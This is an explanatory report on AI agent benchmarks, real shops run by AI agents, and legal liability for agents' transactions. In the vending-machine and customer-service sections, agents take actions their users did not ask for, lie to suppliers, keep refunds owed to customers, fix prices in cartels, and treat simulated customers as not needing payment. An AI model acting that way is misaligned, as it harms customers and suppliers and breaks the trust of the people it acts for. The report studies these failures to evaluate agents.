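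Shi and colleagues also used language models to sort the failures. In about 23% of them, the agent searched inefficiently or guessed what an unclear request meant. In about 14.5%, it misjudged how products affect one another, for example by choosing a savings account with a promotional bonus over one with a higher basic rate. In about 4%, it believed the customer's false claim, for instance that the bank had approved a dispute still under review.

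By May 2026, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5.5 had raised the best score to 37.4%. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* gives its pass^4 as 20.6%, which is 20 of the 97 tasks. If every task had a 37.4% chance of success and failures were independent, pass^4 would be:

*0.374⁴ ≈ 0.02, or 2%*

The real figure is ten times as high, so the failures cluster in particular tasks. Many patterns would fit the two scores. For example, GPT-5.5 would get almost exactly these results if it always solved 18 tasks, solved 37 half the time and never solved the other 42. A bank could learn to send the 42 unsolved tasks to its staff. The 37 uncertain ones are more dangerous, because the bank could conclude from a single successful trial that the agent can handle them.

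Dividing pass^4 by the one-attempt score estimates the chance that a model that solves a task once will also succeed in three further attempts. For GPT-5.5, this is about 55% (20.6 ÷ 37.4). The record-setting version of GPT-5.2 had a pass^4 of 9.3%, which gives only 36%, but GPT-5.2 with a different search method scored 24.7% on one attempt and 13.4% on all four, which gives 54%. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than this second version and was about equally consistent. The two GPT-5.2 versions differ by only four tasks on pass^4, so chance may explain much of the gap between them.

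Sierra's review of the conversations suggests that the better models searched less often but with more precise terms. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, against 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Many models completed the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card. In a real bank, these extra actions could freeze a payment or start an investigation.

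### The newest scores

At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These gaps are smaller than one task in 97, so the order means little. The averages also don't show how consistently a model solves the same task. A model that scores 51.3% could have a pass^4 anywhere from about 7%, if it had the same chance of solving every task, to 51.3%, if it always solved the same ones.

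The rise from 37.4% to 51.3% probably overstates the progress. Pinecone, which sells search software for AI systems, quotes a later score of 46.4% for GPT-5.5, nine points above the model's score in May. The model had the same name, but the benchmark had changed. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that an update to the grading software turned some banking failures into passes and no passes into failures, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New grading rules may therefore account for most of GPT-5.5's gain, although its search tools could also have changed.

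Scores on the older domains are much closer to the maximum. Sierra reports that frontier models routinely pass 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs the airline tasks continuously, and on November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1, a year-old model, led with 80.0%. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, uses the test to detect differences between the services that run a model, because the test no longer distinguishes very well between models.

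An agent in these domains can have a high average success rate and still be unreliable. In the PolicyGuide experiments, GPT-5.4 on its own succeeded in all four attempts at fewer than half of the airline tasks.

The older tasks also provide a tidy policy and working tools, which somebody has to prepare. In Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, from September 2026, AI models had to build the customer-service agents from a simulated company's records. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 alone, the best system tested, passed 23.9% of unseen tasks. Agents built by an experienced engineer working with a model of the same class passed 82.2%. The models rarely asked the simulated client about requirements that only the client knew. On some tasks that the engineers' agents nearly always solved, the models' agents scored 5% when the model had asked no questions and 25% when it had asked two.

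### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k counts every failure the same, whether the agent warned its user or was confidently wrong, and whether it sent a clumsy reply or a $2,000 refund to the wrong person. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files.

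| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Agents often fail at tasks they have solved before |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most agents handle failed tools well, but many do worse when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Newer models are less overconfident, but some still can't tell their successes from their failures |
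| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

For consistency of results, each task gets a score based on its success rate, p:

*outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²*

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36. Some variation remained even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Small rounding differences in the computation can change one word of a model's output, and every later step may then differ.

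Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The researchers' results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers 13 agents. The most accurate agent solved 83.1% of the tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.88, while the least accurate solved 32.1% and had a reliability of 0.69. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and about five sixths of the gap in reliability came from predictability. Consistency was only slightly higher for the most accurate agent, at 0.82 compared with 0.76. Another agent solved 78.5% of the tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.50, below the least accurate agent's 0.69.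 The least accurate agent scored higher largely because it failed the same tasks every time.

Predictability is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. They calculate it from the agent's stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

*predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²*

An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. An upgrade that makes it more accurate can therefore raise that score, even if its confidence still gives no sign of when it will fail. A better test for a business is whether the agent reports lower confidence when it fails, since the business could then send low-confidence cases to its staff. On that measure, the 83.1% agent scored 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

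The researchers kept safety out of the overall average because a rare disaster would barely change it. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity. The most accurate agent scored 0.99, with violations in about 2% of conversations. At that rate, a company with 100,000 conversations a month would have violations in about 2,000 of them.

Consistency matters more when an agent acts without human approval. An agent that is right 90% of the time can save work if a person approves every refund, but if it issues refunds alone, every unpredictable failure reaches a customer.

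### Errors in the measuring instrument

The results page has "clean" in its title because Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, in which an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors. In one, the answer key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed, although the policy allowed this only after the agent had changed or cancelled the booking. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, wrong passenger details or dates in the past. The retail tasks had errors too, including an exchange of an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy prohibited.

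The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. The agents also seem better calibrated on the clean tasks, because an agent looks overconfident when it is right but marked wrong due to a faulty answer key.

If a task's answer key is wrong, even a perfect agent fails on every attempt, and in pass^k results this looks the same as a weakness concentrated in one kind of task. Some of the clustering in τ-Banking may therefore come from errors in the benchmark. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one, but the later grading update still revealed correct runs that the software had marked as failures.

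Random errors have the opposite effect and lower pass^k quickly. In 4 of 194 sampled τ-Banking conversations, the simulated customer made a mistake that could ruin the task. If such mistakes occurred at random and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would score 98% on one attempt but only 92% on succeeding in all four attempts.

Scores can also be too high. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many agents with the same software. Their first airline results used an agent that comes with τ-bench and shows the model a few worked examples before each task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an automated review of the logs found tasks from the test itself among these examples, which the scores alone would not have revealed. The overlap made the scores meaningless, and the team removed them in December 2025, according to HAL's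 *TAU-bench Airline* page.

Liu found another error on the same leaderboard. HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for τ-bench by 13 percentage points on 41 of the airline tasks. The grading software ran only after a conversation had formally ended, and the general agent often stopped without formally ending it. As a result, only 51% of the general agent's conversations were graded, and the rest were recorded as failures. When Liu graded the remaining conversations from the saved logs, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

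Much of that correction came from tasks where the agent should change nothing, such as when it should refuse a request. The software passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on these tasks, whether it understood the policy or gave up. But in 23 of the newly passed conversations, the task required a change and the agent made it correctly.

Updates to a benchmark can change how models rank even when everyone follows the instructions. A later version of τ²-bench changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to old conversations, models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped ranks. In the telecom domain, a program that rebuilt old conversations left out the customer's tools, and four scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

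The HAL team confirmed Liu's findings about its leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but left the old numbers in place. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of conversations they graded and the version of the grading software, which would let readers spot many of these problems with little effort.

A small test can't prove very high reliability, even with a perfect grader. Five runs of the 26 clean airline tasks give 130 conversations. To be 95% confident that its agent mishandles fewer than one refund in 1,000, a shop would need about 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble its own customers' requests.

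## Running a business for months

When an agent runs a shop for months, its earlier decisions affect its later ones. It buys stock with whatever cash it has left, sets prices for goods it has already paid for, and relies on notes it wrote weeks before. A customer-service benchmark, by contrast, resets its database before every conversation, so a wrong refund in one test cannot affect the next. Pass^k assumes that attempts are independent in this way, so it does not apply to an agent running a shop for months.

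Suppose an agent starts with $500, and every two weeks it turns $100 of stock into $130 of cash. If it reinvests everything, it has 500 × 1.3⁴ ≈ $1,428 after eight weeks. If it first spends $300 on drinks that nobody buys, only the other $200 grows, to $571. By then, the $300 mistake has cost it $857. A false note can do similar damage, because an agent that records a delivery that never came may plan as if it had the stock every time it reads the note.

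### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, measured this in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation of a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and can email wholesalers, search the web, and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent does the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or a little over 20,000 words, so it has to keep notes on anything older.

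GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and sets three numbers for each product: base sales, a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. Roughly:

*daily sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price) × adjustments for the day, season, weather and variety*

If a $2 drink sells eight cans a day and has a price elasticity of −1.5, raising its price to $2.50 cuts sales to five. If each can costs $1 wholesale, daily profit falls from $8 to $7.50.

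The score adds the agent's cash, the money in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o averaged $335, which was less than it started with. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. Because unsold stock counts towards the score, agents that bought too much could still score well. In its best run, Sonnet ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of refilling it from storage. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

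Most failures began with a small misreading. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, but failed because the goods arrived later that day. It could have waited a few hours, but it often treated the error as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft and wrote to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that had already arrived.

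A full memory does not explain these breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### How the scores have moved

All of those models are now obsolete. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor benchmark, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is only the final bank balance, so its results can't be compared with those from the first version.

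The next table combines two Andon Labs sources, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Futurism. Each figure is an average of five or six runs that started with $500.

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
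| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |

The leaderboard gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the small gap between them is weak evidence that one is better. GPT-6 Astra's lead over both is larger than the margins, but it earned only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Nobody appears to have earned that much in the simulation.

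A company's newer model sometimes does worse than its older one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It also rewrote its strategy about 100 times per run and ended up with a dozen overlapping notes, some with nearly identical names.

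Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its memory faster, so the software had to condense the history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent lost useful details each time. This explanation fits the results, but the company did not test it by changing only the memory. Lower effort did not help Fable 5, a later Anthropic model.

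In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which should have helped it set prices. But it mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, and bargained weakly. Whether its suspicion caused the small orders is unclear.

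### Agents as competitors

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, and customers nearly always buy the cheapest option. According to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*, the instructions in one version threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

Deception appeared in the solo test as well as in the Arena. Claude World, a website that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that Opus 4.6 told a supplier it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying elsewhere. The lie got it a 40% discount. The model also kept refunds it owed customers and listed this among the year's successes.

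In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. The pricing programs in earlier collusion experiments had reached high prices without communicating, but these agents put their agreement in writing. In a July game described by TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026), three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin and could expect to take nearly every customer. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian version of the same story (Сизов, 2026). When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it, but management never intervened in any dispute.

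Opus 5 made the most money in that round of tests. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

The rate of collusion varies a good deal between models. In another business simulation, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. In the September tests, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but each deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

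These models often detect that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it didn't have to pay customers who weren't real. The Arena may therefore overestimate how often an agent would cheat real people. But an agent running a real shop could wrongly conclude that its customers were part of a test.

### Project Vend, phase one

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products and prices, found suppliers, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

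Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

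Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. When one pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because they were 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed much of this to the model's training to be helpful and to its lack of business software.

In the strangest episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

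### Project Vend, phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the changes in the second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with several new tools:

- a database of customers, suppliers and orders
- an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost
- a web browser for comparing suppliers' prices and delivery times
- payment links, so customers could pay before Claudius ordered
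- reminders

It still needed a person's approval to buy anything. Anthropic also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Its quotes became higher and slower but more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and giveaways fell by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credit. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it tended to misjudge the same situations. The two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, worked better, perhaps because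 its job was clearly separate.

Staff could still lead the agents into trouble. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job, though it had no authority to hire and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage.

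The improved shop had mainly served customers who wanted to buy something. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

### A store and a café

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for physical help. In 2026, the company moved on to premises open to the public.

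Andon Market, a San Francisco store, opened in April under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. *World's first AI store manager* gives the budget as $100,000 and describes Luna signing a lease, bargaining with suppliers and hiring staff. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

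An SFGate reporter who visited in September found that the store had no customers and was losing money quickly. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also describes losses but says the staff seem content. A new shop with an expensive lease can lose money under any manager, and nobody has run a similar store with a human manager for comparison. The store may not be meant to make a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little reason for it to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs.

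Reports on the company's café in Stockholm differ in tone. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks under an agent called Mona. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, gives sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $5,000, and says Mona lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. But ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 while Google's Gemini ran it, and that Andon Labs then switched to a GPT model. The café could have had high sales and still lost money, because sales are counted before subtracting rent, wages and ingredients.

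### What the simulation leaves out

The original simulation modeled customers with a formula, so they could not ask for a discount or claim that their whole department had voted for something. Nor could they get the same drink free from the next refrigerator, as Claudius's customers could when it charged $3 for Coke Zero. The simulation also had no employees or shoplifters. The second version includes scams and refund demands, but its designers at Andon Labs chose them in advance and probably would not have thought of a situation like the one involving onion futures.

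Some failures nevertheless appear in both settings:

| Failure | In a simulation | In a real business |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of its own rules | Opus 4.8 kept a dozen overlapping notes | Luna forgot its policy on lateness |
| Accepting a bad deal | Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership" | Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost |
| Misunderstanding its situation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the daily fee to the FBI | Claudius promised to deliver goods in a blazer |

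The office and simulated businesses differed most in how they treated customers. Seymour Cash tripled refunds, whereas Opus 5 refunded $8.54 in total across six Arena runs. The Arena agent was a newer model under pressure to beat its rivals, and its customers were not colleagues chatting with it on Slack. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so a low refund rate in simulation is a poor guide to how generous the same model would be in an office.

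Andon Labs now copies the state of a real business into a simulation and runs the simulation from that point, which makes tests of real conditions repeatable. This could show, for example, whether a different model would have ordered the same stock on the same day.

### Better models or better procedures?

Project Vend's results are not enough to answer this question, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed between the phases. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of asking for discounts. Separating the causes would take at least four versions of the shop: the old model with the old tools, the old model with the new tools, the new model with the old tools, and the new model with the new tools. Anthropic reported results for the first and last.

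Vending-Bench gives every model the same tools, so differences in score come mostly from the models and their settings. The model appears to matter a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra earned nearly three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. But business skill differs from general ability. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents before releasing Opus 4.8, which did worse than its predecessor. According to Andon Labs, the same training had contributed to earlier models' dishonesty.

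One argument for procedures is that some of the remedies are simple. A minimum price in the checkout software, like a spending limit on payments, would have prevented the below-cost tungsten sales whichever model ran the shop. *AutoVend* (2026) tests a fuller version of this idea on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and need a paid visit for every restock. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a fixed rule for managing inventory. A shop could use such a rule for routine orders and leave the agent to find suppliers and answer customers, which Claudius did fairly well from the start.

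## Who is responsible when an agent transacts

When an agent makes an ordinary purchase, the user, the AI company, the merchant and the payment company each have a reason to blame another. They may disagree about whether the agent was allowed on the merchant's site, whether its order binds the user, and who bears the loss if the order was a mistake. American and European law generally treats the agent as a tool, so the harder problem is deciding which person was using it.

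### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on access concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account.

Amazon (2025) set out its complaints in a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025. According to the letter, Perplexity had previously shopped through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult for customers, and had then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent in the store. It put up a technical barrier on August 19, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity had also declined to label the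 Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

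On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The dispute at that stage was about whose permission counted, since customers had let Comet into their accounts but Amazon had refused. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Chesney sided with Amazon. She had a precedent in the 2016 case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in that case that a platform could shut out another company even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Amazon could easily prove a loss because its staff had spent time building tools to block Comet.

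The ban seems never to have taken effect. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit suspended it on March 16, a day before it was due to begin. The court later extended the suspension until the end of the appeal.

### How the screenshots decided the appeal

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They concentrated on who had accessed Amazon's computers, which mattered only if one looked closely at how Comet works. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises their account, which runs roughly as follows:

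1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant clicks the button, and the user's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon. To "access" a computer means to enter it, and the judges found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant could not have entered them either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word refers to a person. The opinion states, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions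 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the only remaining party who could have accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The court in that case had also mostly assumed access and discussed whether Facebook had authorised it. California's law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to a person who gains or causes access, so Amazon's second claim failed as well.

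Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts. It seems odd that a company can choose every click and avoid liability because its instructions pass through somebody else's laptop. But the judges also ruled as they did because the CFAA is a criminal law too, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. If the agent ran on Perplexity's own servers, that concern would be just as strong, but the argument about instructions passing through the shopper's laptop would not apply.

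The judges also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer lasting harm without the injunction. Amazon argued in part that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. Experiments such as ACES suggest that agents sometimes choose badly, but most of that harm falls on the shopper.

### What Amazon can still try

The ruling covers only two anti-hacking laws and one product, on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Applied to the ways an agent can shop, the reasoning gives roughly these results:

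| How the agent reaches the shop | Who contacts the shop's servers | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| A browser on the user's computer | The user's browser | The AI company has probably not accessed them |
| A browser on the AI company's servers | The AI company | Undecided, with more risk for the AI company |
| Endpoints that the shop provides | Usually the AI company | The shop has given permission, within whatever limits it set |

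An agent that waits several days for a price to drop will often fall into the second row, because the user's laptop may be closed when the price falls. The ruling therefore gives the least protection to the purchases that agents make most independently.

Amazon can also rely on contract law. The judges wrote in a footnote that their decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

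But the people who most clearly agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers. Amazon could close their accounts or sue them, but that would be unpopular. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon might have to show that the company also accepted the terms, or use another theory, such as that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break them. Wilson Sonsini also mentions trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. Enforcing every website's ban on agents could make people liable by accident during ordinary browsing, while enforcing none would deprive site owners of a power they need against hostile visitors.

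Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depended on a description of how the system works, so a finding that the description was wrong could reopen the question of access.

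Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. A pop-up told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them. The August ruling limits Amazon's claims against AI companies under anti-hacking law but does not require Amazon to allow their agents on its site.

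### When software makes the contract

If an AI agent orders an espresso machine in the United States, the order can bind its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that almost every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if nobody was aware of the agent's actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day let software act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

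The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but adds a condition. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. If a user installs an agent, gives it a card and tells it to buy a machine, attribution is easy. It is harder if the user asked only for a recommendation, or if text written by someone else caused the agent to place the order.

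Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an employer who tells an employee to spend at most $300 can still owe $340 to a shop that reasonably believed the employee had permission to spend that much. This doctrine is hard to apply to software because American agency law defines an agent as a person. A court could still reach much the same result by treating the software's order as the user's own act. The shop would have a weaker claim if it had received a mandate that stated the limit.

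The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations body for trade law, has no force until a country adopts it. It attributes an automated system's actions according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result is not enough by itself to avoid attribution, so a user could not cancel an order just by proving that nobody could have predicted it.

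A business can also be held responsible for what its agent tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Mistakes in an automated deal

A binding contract can sometimes be undone because of a mistake. UETA has a rule for human errors, such as a shopper typing 10 instead of 1. The shopper can cancel if the shop's software gave no chance to correct the error, but must tell the shop promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them.

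The rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with the other side's software. If the user's own agent mistakenly orders ten machines, the user has made no such error, so the rule probably does not apply. The consequences of a wrong quantity could therefore depend on whether a person or a model entered it.

Another UETA rule may help more. It applies when the two sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That side can cancel if the procedure would have caught the error. A court might treat checking the user's signed mandate as such a procedure. If the mandate allowed one machine and the shop accepted an order for ten without checking it, the user would have a good argument for cancelling. The rule would not help if the mandate itself was wrong, because the check would not have caught the error.

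Otherwise, the general law of mistake applies. An American court may release someone from a contract because of a serious one-sided mistake, for instance if the other party had reason to know about it. A shop might have reason to know of a mistake if an agent ordered ten espresso machines for a small flat, but it would not if the agent bought a $290 machine when an equally good one cost $200.

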